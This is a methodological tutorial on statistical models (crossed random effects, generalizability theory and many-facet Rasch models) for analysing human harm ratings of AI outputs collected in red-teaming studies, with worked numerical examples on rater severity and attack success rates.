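# Crossed random-effects models for human harm ratings in red teaming

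## Harm ratings and why they are not independent

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find out what harmful material it will produce. An attacker writes prompts meant to provoke the model, and people judge how harmful its responses are. AI companies and researchers use these judgments to compare models and to check whether a new version is safer than the one before it. But a harm rating depends not only on the response but also on the prompt and conversation behind it, and on the person judging, since some people call far more responses harmful than others do. A crossed random-effects model is a statistical model that tries to measure these influences separately, using data in which several people have judged the same responses.

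Here, an *output* is the response or conversation being judged, a *rater* is the person who judges it, and an *attacker* is the person who writes the prompts. *Rater severity* is a rater's tendency to judge any output more harmful than other raters would, regardless of how harmful the output is.

### From attack to rating

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how 324 US crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks on models built by Anthropic. For each attack, a worker typed a short description of the plan, then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. After each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker, as the attack's first rater, scored how well it had made the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The stored record,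 which *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) describes field by field, holds the transcript, the type of model, the worker's description of the plan and the rating.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) separated prompt writing from rating. Their 26 professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, and the researchers sent each one to four models. Then 12 raters scored every output from 1 ("Not at all harmful") to 5 ("Extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it. Each prompt therefore led to 48 ratings, for a total of 34,848.

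Other projects use coarser formats. For *TreeTeaming* (2026), a study of automated attacks on models that read images, three annotators labelled 200 outputs as harmful or not, and the researchers used the majority label as ground truth for checking automated judges. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked raters whether a chatbot conversation contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and so on, with the answers "No" (safe), "Unsure" and "Yes" (unsafe). Researchers also convert one format into another. For part of their analysis, Ganguli and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure.

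### Three raters, four outputs

Suppose three raters score four outputs on a scale from 0 to 4. Rater A always scores one point below rater B, and rater C always scores one point above rater B.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average of all three | Average without the score in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (0) | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 | (3) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Output 3 | (1) | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
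| Output 4 | 2 | 3 | (4) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Ratings are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict another. These twelve are not independent, because ratings in the same row share an output and ratings in the same column share a rater. If B gave output 4 a 3, A and C probably gave it fairly high scores too. If C scored outputs 1 and 2 higher than everyone else did, C probably did the same for output 3.

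The textbook margin of error would treat the 34,848 ratings in Ford and colleagues' second phase as independent, even though they came from 12 people. Having the same 12 people score another thousand outputs would reveal very little about how a thirteenth person would score.

Now suppose that the team collected only two ratings per output, so the scores in brackets are missing. Each rater scores outputs 2 and 3 identically, but their averages differ by a full point because rater C scored output 3 in place of rater A. Outputs 3 and 4 have the same average, although every rater who saw both would rate output 4 as more harmful. A plain average doesn't separate the severity of the raters from the harmfulness of the outputs. If every rater scores every output, the ranking is correct because severity shifts all the averages by the same amount, but the level of the averages still depends on which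 raters took part.

A majority vote also depends on who the raters are. If a 3 or 4 counts as harmful, only output 4 in the complete table is judged harmful by a majority. The *attack success rate*, the proportion of attack attempts whose outputs raters judge harmful, is then one in four. If a second rater as harsh as C replaces A, a majority also judges outputs 2 and 3 harmful, and the rate rises to three in four although the outputs are the same. If the team keeps only the majority labels, nobody can trace the change afterwards.

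### Crossed, nested and partly crossed designs

Whether an analyst can undo this mixing depends on who rated what. In a *crossed design* raters judge several outputs and several raters judge each output. Ford and colleagues' second phase is fully crossed, with every one of the 12 raters scoring all 2,904 outputs. So is the smaller of the two DICES data sets, for which 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. (Aroyo and colleagues later dropped 19 of them for poor-quality work.)

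In a *nested design*, one grouping sits inside another. For example, a company might send each output to three crowdworkers who rate nothing else. The spread within each trio shows how much raters differ in total, but not whether some are harsh about everything or people react differently to that particular output. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that no analysis can separate these two explanations when raters are nested within the things they rate. Conversations can also be nested within attackers. In the Anthropic data, each conversation belongs to one attacker, and about 50 workers supplied roughly 80% of the attacks. Where the only rating is the attacker's own, a run of 4s could mean that the attacker is skilled or that they score generously.

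Most large rating projects fall somewhere in between, because having everyone rate everything is expensive. In a *partly crossed design*, each rater judges a subset of the outputs, and the subsets overlap. In the larger DICES data set, for example, 173 raters each rated part of a pool of 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The first phase of the Ford study, reported in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), came close to full crossing. Its 17 raters gave 47,408 of a possible 49,368 ratings. The gap is about the size one would expect from the rule that raters could not score outputs to their own prompts.

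A data set can have both crossed and nested factors. In the Ford study, raters are crossed with outputs and models with prompts, while outputs are nested within prompts and prompts within attackers.

### Fixed and random effects

Once the design is known, the analyst has to decide how to treat each influence on the ratings. A *fixed effect* is a separate estimate for an influence that is itself of interest. Ford and colleagues used fixed effects for the eight models they compared because they wanted to learn whether, for example, GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. They also used fixed effects for the type of prompt (text only, or text with an image) and for the raters' age group and gender.

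A *random effect* is a deviation that belongs to one rater, output or prompt and that the analyst treats as a draw from a distribution. The analyst usually wants to know how widely these deviations spread. Ford and colleagues gave each rater and each prompt a random effect. The raters stand in for all the other people the researchers might have hired, and the 726 prompts stand in for others that attackers might have written, so no single rater's deviation is of interest in itself. Random effects are crossed when the groups they belong to are crossed, as raters and prompts are here.

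Treating raters as fixed or random changes what the results mean. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade the writing of second-language learners, gives an example with three models as raters. Treating the models as random gives a reliability of .93, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Treating them as fixed raises it to .98, but that figure applies only to the judgments of those three models, not to those of any capable model. Similarly, a safety team with three permanent policy reviewers may treat them as fixed if it only wants to know what those three think. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should rarely, if ever, be treated as fixed. For harm ratings it is hard to disagree, because people who read that a model is harmful in 5% of cases will take the figure as a statement about the model rather than about the opinions of three reviewers.

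### What agreement coefficients measure

Most red-teaming papers that use several raters deal with their differences in another way, by reporting an agreement coefficient. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort outputs into categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of outputs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

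If two raters label 100 outputs as harmful or not and disagree on 20, they might be a harsh rater who flags 40 outputs and a mild one who flags 20 of those same 40, so that every disagreement runs in one direction. They might also be an evenly matched pair who flag 30 each, with 20 in common. Cohen's kappa is 0.55 for the harsh and mild pair and 0.52 for the evenly matched pair, while Scott's pi, an older coefficient, is 0.52 for both, so neither coefficient is enough to tell which kind of pair produced the ratings. *Judging the Judges* (2024) explains that kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of flagging, and so treats part of the difference between the raters as expected, whereas Scott's pi uses one pooled rate.

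When one rater of harm is harsher than another across the board, an analyst can estimate the difference and correct for it, but no such correction exists when raters hold different views about particular outputs. The distinction therefore matters for harm ratings, although Cohen did not think it mattered. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) quotes his 1960 verdict on disagreement that arises only because raters have different overall rates: "in short, it is disagreement".

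A published kappa does not show why raters disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters, was 0.32 on the 0 to 4 scale and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised the yes/no figure to 0.55. Agreement was weak, but either one harsh reviewer or three equally severe reviewers who objected to different conversations could have produced these numbers.

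The coefficients also depend on which outputs people rated. From the same ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs, Ford and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, which most readers would call poor, and a Gwet's AC2 of 0.96, which is close to perfect. About 81% of those ratings were "not at all harmful", and most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. Alpha compares disagreement with the overall spread of the ratings, so small disagreements lower it sharply when nearly all the outputs get similar ratings, while AC2 uses a different baseline for chance. Alpha can also differ between papers. For the first-phase outputs of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Van Doren and Ford give an alpha of 0.53 and the later paper gives 0.28.

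Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish coefficients of *agreement*, which count differences in rater severity as error, from coefficients of *consistency*, which ignore them. A gap between the two suggests that raters differ in severity, but only if the data are at least partly crossed. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes a more direct approach, estimating severity differences and the remaining disagreement in one statistical model. It compares nine language models with human raters on the ten questions of a hate-speech rubric. After accounting for each language model's overall severity, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question still showed a significant difference. The language models seemed to read the severe questions more literally than people did but apply the general label "hate speech" more broadly, a pattern that a single severity score for each model would not show.

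### The criterion behind the rating

Even identical raters would give different ratings if the question changed. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and asked raters how successful the attack was. Ford and colleagues asked about the output's impact and described each point on the scale. A 4, for instance, means significant harm with long-lasting consequences. A refusal that mentions bombs, or a working recipe for something trivial, could score quite differently under the two sets of instructions.

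*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let their automated evaluator determine what counted as harm. Only 13 of the 76 used human annotation.

The team then applied eight automated evaluators from that literature to identical outputs. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts that ask GPT-4o to act as judge. For one attack method, the researchers had 520 outputs from each of two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and a person had labelled all 1,040. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama-2 outputs and 5.0% of the Llama-3 outputs. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The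 classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave a higher rate for Llama-2 (4.4%) than for Llama-3 (1.9%), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the reverse ranking, with 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, and that difference remained significant after correction. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's 1 to 5 scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

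Some of these evaluators behave like harsh raters and some do not. The list of refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48 outputs that the human had labelled as successes and added 27 others, which looks a lot like severity. OpenAI's tool flagged 58 outputs, close to the human's 48, but it missed 35 of the human's successes and added 45 others. Its kappa against the human labels was only .21. Part of the disagreement was plain error, because 32 of the 34 Llama-3 outputs that the tool flagged and the human did not were refusals according to the phrase list.

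Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as a measurement problem, shows how errors like these can make equally safe models appear different. Suppose two models each produce harmful outputs on 5% of attacks and a judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of one model's harmless outputs and 4% of the other's, the measured rates are about 5.5% and 8.3%. Human raters can cause the same kind of false gap if the harsher ones see more of one model's outputs.

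In Wan and colleagues' study, the first author wrote the labelling criterion after a pilot round and then labelled all 1,040 outputs alone. For a request about weapons or hacking, an output counted as a success if it offered steps toward the goal, even steps that might not work. For fake news or insults, it had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. This criterion is more explicit than those in most of the papers in the review, and the researchers present the labels as one reference point, not as the truth. But they note that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Another annotator using the same criterion might have counted more or fewer than 48 successes. How much such judgments vary between people cannot be estimated from one annotator's labels, and the best evaluator's kappa of .81 measures only its agreement with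 that annotator.

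## The crossed random-effects model and its variance shares

The usual crossed random-effects model for harm ratings is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a regression with random effects that works for outcomes that are not normally distributed, such as yes/no labels.

Psychologists who study language needed crossed random effects before red teams did. Experimenters who time people's reactions to words sample both people and words, and Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that the analysis has to allow for both. The methods of the time could do this only indirectly, by combining one test across people with another across words. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, showed how to include people and words in a single regression as crossed random effects. In their constructed example, the average reaction takes 522.2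 milliseconds. The first participant is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, and people react to the first word 28.3 milliseconds faster than to the average word, so the model predicts a reaction time of 467.7 milliseconds. The recorded time was 466 milliseconds, and the model treats the difference as noise.

For harm ratings, the rater takes the participant's place and the output takes the word's.

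### Yes/no ratings

Adding effects together works for milliseconds but not for probabilities, because a few large effects could push a probability below 0 or above 1. The model therefore adds them on the scale of log-odds. If P is the probability that a rater flags an output as harmful, the odds are P / (1 − P), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and the log-odds can take any value in either direction. For rater j and output i, the model is:

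log(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = μ + r_j + o_i

r_j ~ Normal(0, σ_r²), o_i ~ Normal(0, σ_o²)

The intercept μ is the log-odds of a flag when an average rater judges an average output. The severity r_j is positive for a rater who flags more than average, and the output effect o_i is positive for an output that attracts more flags than average. The rater and output effects are normally distributed and independent of each other, with variances σ_r² and σ_o² estimated from the data.

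Both distributions have a mean of zero by convention, so a rater's severity is relative to the population the raters came from. If a company recruits only harsh raters, their shared harshness goes into the intercept and nobody's severity looks unusual.

The model's *link function* is the logit, which converts a probability into log-odds. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend the same link for tasks that an AI model passes or fails. Most groupings in their framework are nested, with questions inside topics and topics inside broader domains, but the equation has the same form.

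Suppose the intercept is −1, and two raters have severities of −1 and +1. The table gives each rater's log-odds and probability of flagging each of two outputs.

| | Output effect +1 | Output effect −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with severity −1 | −1, or 27% | −4, or 2% |
| Rater with severity +1 | +1, or 73% | −2, or 12% |

The two raters differ by 2 on the log-odds scale for every output, so the harsher rater's odds of flagging are always about 7.4 times the milder rater's. The gap in probability is 46 percentage points for the first output but only 10 for the second. Raters who look interchangeable on a well-behaved AI model, which mostly produces plain refusals, may therefore disagree badly on borderline material. An analyst who compared only their flagging rates would conclude that the raters had changed, although their severities had stayed the same.

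### Ordered ratings and thresholds

Ratings from 0 to 4, or from "safe" to "unsafe", need one more idea. Imagine that each rater perceives some amount of harm on a continuous *latent scale*, which nobody observes directly:

perceived harm = r_j + o_i + e_ij

The last term, e_ij, covers everything that the rater's severity and the output's average harm do not explain. It combines momentary noise, such as a lapse of attention, with the *rater-by-output interaction*, which is a rater's particular reaction to a particular output. With only one rating per rater-output pair, the model cannot separate the two.

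The scale has cut points, or *thresholds*, and the rater's answer depends on which thresholds the perceived harm exceeds. A five-point scale has four of them. The probability of a rating in category k or lower is:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(τ_k − r_j − o_i)

Here τ_k is the threshold between category k and the next one up, and F is the cumulative distribution function of e_ij. The model is called a *cumulative logit* model if e_ij is logistic and a *cumulative probit* model if e_ij is standard normal. The yes/no model is the special case with a single threshold, and its intercept is that threshold with the sign reversed. All raters share the same thresholds in this model, so a harsh rater perceives more harm everywhere but uses the scale the same way as everyone else.

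Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted cumulative probit models to ratings of the 1,340 chatbot conversations in the two DICES data sets. They reduced each rater's answers about a conversation to one label, coded 0 for safe, 1 for unsure and 2 for unsafe. The label was unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any safety question. In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Of 104 raters, 35 called it safe, 8 were unsure and 61 called it unsafe.

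If perceived harm is normally distributed across raters, those counts determine the thresholds for this conversation. The threshold between safe and unsure lies 0.42 standard deviations below the average perceived harm, and the one between unsure and unsafe lies 0.22 below it, so "unsure" covers only a fifth of a standard deviation. The model estimates the width of this band from the data, whereas a plain average of the codes 0, 1 and 2 treats the step from safe to unsure as equal to the step from unsure to unsafe.

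Ganguli and colleagues merged neighbouring categories when they counted a 3 or 4 as a success. If the original ratings followed a cumulative logit model, the resulting yes/no labels follow the yes/no model with the same rater severities, and the threshold between 2 and 3 determines the intercept. Merging makes the estimates less precise because it discards the finer ratings.

### Variance shares on the latent scale

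A *variance component* is the estimated variance of one set of random effects, such as the rater severities. Dividing it by the total variance on the latent scale gives its *variance share*:

rater share = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_o² + σ_e²)

output share = σ_o² / (σ_r² + σ_o² + σ_e²)

The University of Bristol's *Partitioning variation across levels*, a guide for users of multilevel models, calls the same quantity the "variance partition coefficient".

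Yes/no labels contain no information about the size of σ_e², the variance of the leftover term. Doubling every severity, output effect, threshold and noise term would leave every rating unchanged. The analyst therefore has to set the scale, and does so by choosing a link function. A logit link fixes σ_e² at π²/3 (about 3.29), the variance of a standard logistic distribution, and a probit link fixes it at 1, the variance of a standard normal distribution.

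In a logit model with a rater variance of 1 and an output variance of 1.25, for example, the total variance is 1 + 1.25 + 3.29 = 5.54, where 3.29 is the residual variance. Rater severity accounts for 18% of the total, outputs for 23%, and the residual for 59%. The rater and output shares are also correlations. Two raters' perceptions of the same output correlate at 0.23, and one rater's perceptions of two different outputs correlate at 0.18.

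A probit model of the same ratings would give a rater variance of about 0.30 and an output variance of about 0.38, because the probit scale has a larger unit. The shares would hardly change, but variance components from logit and probit studies are comparable only after rescaling.

Because the residual variance is fixed at 3.29, less noise in the judgments appears as larger rater and output variances. Suppose a second team judges the same outputs and its members differ in severity exactly as much as the first team's do, but they read more carefully, so their noise has half the standard deviation. The residual variance stays at 3.29 and the other variances are multiplied by four, so the rater variance comes out as 4 instead of 1 and the output variance as 5 instead of 1.25. A reader who compared the two rater variances would wrongly conclude that the careful team differed more in severity.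 If rater and output determined every judgment completely, no finite variances would fit.

Omitting a source of variation distorts the estimates of the others. Baayen and colleagues simulated reaction times with standard deviations of 80 for participants, 40 for items and 50 for noise. A model with both random effects estimated them at 77, 39 and 50. When they left out the item effect, the noise estimate rose to 62 because it absorbed the variation between items. A probit model for yes/no ratings fixes the noise variance at 1, so the omitted variation shrinks the other estimates instead. If outputs have a variance of 1.25, ignoring them divides every rater's severity by √(1 + 1.25), or 1.5, which makes raters look a third less different from one another than they are.

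Latent-scale shares also differ from shares of the variance in the labels themselves. Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002) point out in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models* that for discrete outcomes, the division of variance depends on the values of the predictors. The Bristol guide lists four ways to divide the variance, including the latent-variable method used here and simulation, in which the analyst draws many random effects, converts them into probabilities and measures how much the probabilities vary.

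In the example above, raters and outputs together account for 41% of the latent variance whatever the intercept is, but their share of the variance in the yes/no labels is 29% when the intercept is 0, 24% when it is −2 and 13% when it is −4. A safer AI model has a lower intercept, so raters and outputs would explain less of the variance in its labels even if raters differed in severity just as much. The latent-scale share is therefore better for comparing how much raters differ across AI models with different rates of harm, while the label-scale share is closer to what someone sees in a spreadsheet of flags.

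Homan and colleagues first fitted a model with only raters and conversations as random effects, which together accounted for 59% of the latent-scale variance. Since the probit residual variance is 1, their combined variance was about 1.4, but how it divides between raters and conversations cannot be worked out from this figure. They then added the raters' race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, along with the phase of data collection. The variance explained by the whole model rose only from 59% to 60%, but the new predictors accounted for 28%. Most of what they explained had apparently been attributed to the random effects in the first model. A variance share therefore depends on which predictors the model includes. The comparison is a little uncertain because 44 raters did not give their race or ethnicity, and the two models may not have used the same ratings.

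### The typical rate and the average rate

Many readers will want a single percentage from the model, and there are two candidates. Converting the intercept alone to a probability gives the chance that an average rater flags an average output. The other candidate is the average probability over all raters and outputs, which is what an attack success rate estimates.

In a logit model, the rate for an average rater and an average output differs from the average rate over all raters and outputs, whereas in a linear model of reaction times the two would be equal. Suppose the intercept is −2 and the variances are again 1 and 1.25, so the random effects have a combined standard deviation of √2.25, or 1.5. The rate for an average rater and an average output is then 12%. If the combined effect of rater and output is one standard deviation higher, the log-odds are −0.5 and the rate is 38%, an increase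 of 26 points. If it is one standard deviation lower, the rate is 3%, a decrease of 9 points. The increases outweigh the decreases, so the average rate over all raters and outputs exceeds 12%.

A common approximation shrinks the intercept toward zero before converting it:

average log-odds ≈ μ / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here σ² is the combined variance of the random effects. With the numbers above, the formula gives a logit of −1.5, or about 18%, and exact numerical integration gives 19%. For a probit model, μ / √(1 + σ²) is exact. The average rate always lies between the typical rate and 50%.

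Baayen and colleagues stress that a fixed-effect coefficient describes the average, unknown person and the average, unknown item. If a safety team converts its intercept into a percentage and publishes 12%, that figure is valid for an average rater judging an average output, but the team's raters would flag about 19% of outputs overall.

The difference also matters when comparing AI models. Suppose a second AI model has the same intercept of −2 but an output variance of 4 instead of 1.25. Its typical output is no worse, but its outputs are less consistent, and the average rate rises from 19% to 24%. Anyone who compared only the intercepts would call the two models equally safe, although an attacker who keeps trying would find more harmful outputs in the second. For red teaming, the average rate is usually the better figure to report first, and the intercept mainly helps explain it.

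### Estimating the severity of one rater

Once the variances are known, the analyst can also estimate each rater's severity. A random-effects model takes the average amount by which a rater's scores exceed what other raters would have given the same outputs, and pulls it toward zero. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, is stronger for raters with fewer ratings, because a rater who has judged only two outputs may have scored them high by chance.

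The formula is simplest for a numerical rating scale and an ordinary linear model, if the output effects are taken as known:

estimated severity = [nσ_r² / (nσ_r² + σ_e²)] × average deviation

Here n is the number of outputs the rater judged. Suppose severities have a variance of 0.25 and the residual variance is 1. Two raters each scored their outputs 0.9 points above expectation on average, but the first judged 2 outputs and the second judged 10. For the first rater, the factor in square brackets is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, so the estimated severity is 0.30. For the second, the factor is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71, so the estimate is 0.64. With hundreds of ratings, the factor would approach 1.

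Luettgau and colleagues call this mechanism partial pooling, because each estimate draws on the rest of the data. In a crossed model the output effects are also uncertain, so the software estimates severities and output effects jointly, and no formula this short applies. For yes/no labels there is no exact formula, but the behaviour is similar and arguably more useful. If a rater flagged both of the two outputs they rated, their raw log-odds are infinite, but the random-effects estimate is finite and moderate, as it should be after two ratings.

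However, shrinkage biases the severity estimates of unusual raters toward the average. A rater whose true severity is 0.9 points above average will look much milder until they have judged many outputs. Anyone who uses shrunken severities to decide which raters need retraining will mostly select those with long records.

An analyst also cannot recover the variance component from the spread of the shrunken estimates. In the example, the true severities have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the estimates for raters with only two ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. The model estimates the variance directly from the ratings and calculates the individual severities afterwards, which is why Baayen and colleagues do not count the severities as parameters. With 1,000 participants and 10,000 items, crossed random effects add only two variances to the model, yet the analyst can then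 calculate 11,000 individual adjustments. Because of shrinkage, these are not 11,000 independent quantities, but Baayen and colleagues admit that counting them as two parameters is too simple.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers worked out the same decomposition, as part of generalizability theory, decades before software for crossed GLMMs existed. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser as the first on the subject. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Rajaratnam, but that the research behind it took place mainly in the 1960s.

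The 1963 article dealt with one source of variation, such as different raters. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended the theory to several sources at once. They observe that people interpret a child's intelligence test score the same way whether Smith or Jones gave the test, on a Tuesday or a Friday. Any one score is a sample from all the scores that would have been acceptable. The ideal basis for a decision would be their average, which the paper calls the *universe score*. An output's universe score would be its average rating across all the raters the safety team would have accepted.

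To estimate how far an observed score may lie from that ideal, they write the score as a grand mean plus an effect for the person, an effect for each condition of measurement, the interactions between them and a residual. The variance of a single score is then the sum of the variances of these parts. With outputs in place of persons and raters as the only condition, this gives:

rating = μ + output effect + rater effect + residual

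The twelve ratings by raters A, B and C in the complete table above show how the calculation works. The raters' averages are 1, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 1. The outputs' averages are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 0.67. Normally the analyst would subtract the contribution of residual noise from each variance, but this table has no residual noise because every rating is exactly the sum of its rater's and its output's effects. Raters therefore account for 60% of the variance and outputs for 40%.

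Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through a larger example in which people write essays on several prompts and several raters score each essay. The seven estimated variance components, with their shares of the total, are:

| Source of variance | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 | 39% |
| Prompts | 0.06 | 9% |
| Raters | 0.02 | 3% |
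| Persons by prompts | 0.15 | 23% |
| Persons by raters | 0.04 | 6% |
| Prompts by raters | 0.00 | 0% |
| Residual | 0.12 | 19% |

The rater component measures how much raters differ in severity. The person-by-rater component measures how much raters differ in how they rank the writers. In this example, the choice of prompt matters much more than the choice of rater, mainly because some writers do well on one prompt and badly on another.

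Which components count as error depends on the decision. Suppose all the writers share the same three prompts and two raters. The error variance is then 0.09 for ranking the writers and 0.12 for judging them against a fixed standard. It is lower for ranking because differences in rater severity and prompt difficulty affect every writer equally and cancel out. The *generalizability coefficient* is the variance between writers divided by the sum of that variance and the ranking error, here 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. This is the shrinkage factor again, applied to the writers instead of the raters. A writer whose average is one point above the group mean has an estimated universe score 0.74 points above that mean.

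Generalizability theory in this form uses the raw scores, so it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. This assumption is poor when most outputs get the lowest score, because raters of very different severity will all give a 0 to an obvious refusal. However, the residual variance is estimated rather than fixed by convention, so an analyst can see whether one team's ratings are noisier than another's, provided both used the same scale.

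The traditional calculation also relies on mean squares from an analysis of variance. Baayen and colleagues object that these estimates do not optimise any overall measure of fit, and that deriving them becomes very difficult with several crossed factors or unbalanced data. Mixed-model software avoids this difficulty, and analysts can use it to estimate the components of generalizability theory. The theory's distinction between a universe score and different kinds of error is just as useful for a GLMM, but it does not determine which raters belong in the universe. Brennan leaves that choice to the investigator. One investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another might want high school teachers. A safety team must likewise choose between, say, policy specialists and members of the public.

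### The many-facet Rasch model

A second tradition in educational testing began with the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. His model of 1960 expresses the chance of a correct answer in terms of a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added the severity of the judge:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

B is the ability of the person examined, D the difficulty of the task, C the severity of the judge and F_k the height of the step from category k − 1 to category k. The left-hand side is the log-odds of receiving a rating of k rather than k − 1. Severity has a minus sign because a severe examiner gives lower marks, whereas a severe rater of harm gives higher ones. If raters label outputs only as harmful or not, the output's harmfulness replaces the person's ability, the task term is removed, and the equation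 becomes the yes/no model from the start of this section.

With more than two categories, the models differ slightly. The Rasch model compares each category only with its neighbour, whereas a cumulative model compares everything up to a category with everything above it. The Rasch form does not in general hold after categories are merged, so severities estimated from five-point ratings may differ from those estimated from yes/no versions of the same ratings.

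Linacre and colleagues applied their model to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, using a scale from 0 to 3. Three judges shared each candidate's tasks, and the combination of judges varied. The judges' estimated severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 in log-odds, far more than chance would produce. One candidate had a total of 25 points and another had 33, but after adjustment for their judges, their estimated abilities were nearly the same, at 0.43 and 0.41. With a pass mark of 30 raw points, the first would have failed and the second passed. A third candidate also had 25 points but an adjusted estimate of only −0.19. Adjusting for severity doesn't remove the uncertainty of having few ratings, and the gap of 0.62 between the first and third candidates was not quite conclusive (p = 0.1).

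The main difference from a crossed random-effects model is that Linacre and colleagues estimate a separate severity for each judge without assuming that the severities come from a common distribution, so the estimates are not shrunk toward the mean. Judges M and N both have an estimated severity of −0.33, although M gave 530 ratings and N only 240. The 15 severity estimates have a standard deviation of 0.24, or about 0.22 after allowing for estimation error. If the model assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, the estimates would shrink to roughly −0.30 for M and −0.26 for N.

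The choice hardly matters for a panel like this, with hundreds of ratings per judge, but it matters a great deal for crowdworkers who rate a handful of outputs each. Some of them will flag everything or nothing, and the Rasch analysis has no finite severity estimate for those raters. A random-effects model also gives the variance of severities directly, which a team needs to predict what new raters would do. The advantage of the Rasch approach is that it does not require severities to be normally distributed. They might not be if, for instance, a company draws half its raters from a strict policy team and half from the general public.

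Linacre and colleagues go further, arguing that the model yields "judge-freed" measures, meaning that a candidate would get the same measure whichever judges from the relevant group did the rating. This holds only if the effects are additive, so that a severe judge is equally severe about everything. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert and not a "scoring machine", so the model does allow two equally severe raters to give the same output different ratings. But if some raters are harsh about insults and lenient about weapons, a single severity value per rater cannot make the measures independent of which raters were chosen.

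*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of AI outputs. The data came from OpenAI and consisted of summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, of 639 news articles. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were severe on most sources, and three were lenient on most. A model called T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained directly on reference summaries. The ranking changed somewhat under an item response model without rater effects, and more sharply when the model included the raters' severity and their use of the scale.

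It is harder to tell whether the adjusted ranking is better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model that included the source of each summary, so they fitted the Rasch model separately for each source. Severity is relative within each fit, and the same rater's estimated severity varied noticeably between sources, sometimes based on few ratings. Some of the change in the ranking could therefore come from how the separate scales line up rather than from the correction for severe raters.

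## Separating prompt, conversation and model effects within an output's score

In the equations so far, each output has a single effect, which mixes the prompt, the AI model that answered and an element of chance, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A team that wants to compare AI models or find the most dangerous prompts has to split this effect. For rater j judging response t from AI model l to prompt k, the yes/no equation becomes:

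log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + r_j + p_k + m_l + (pm)_kl + s_klt

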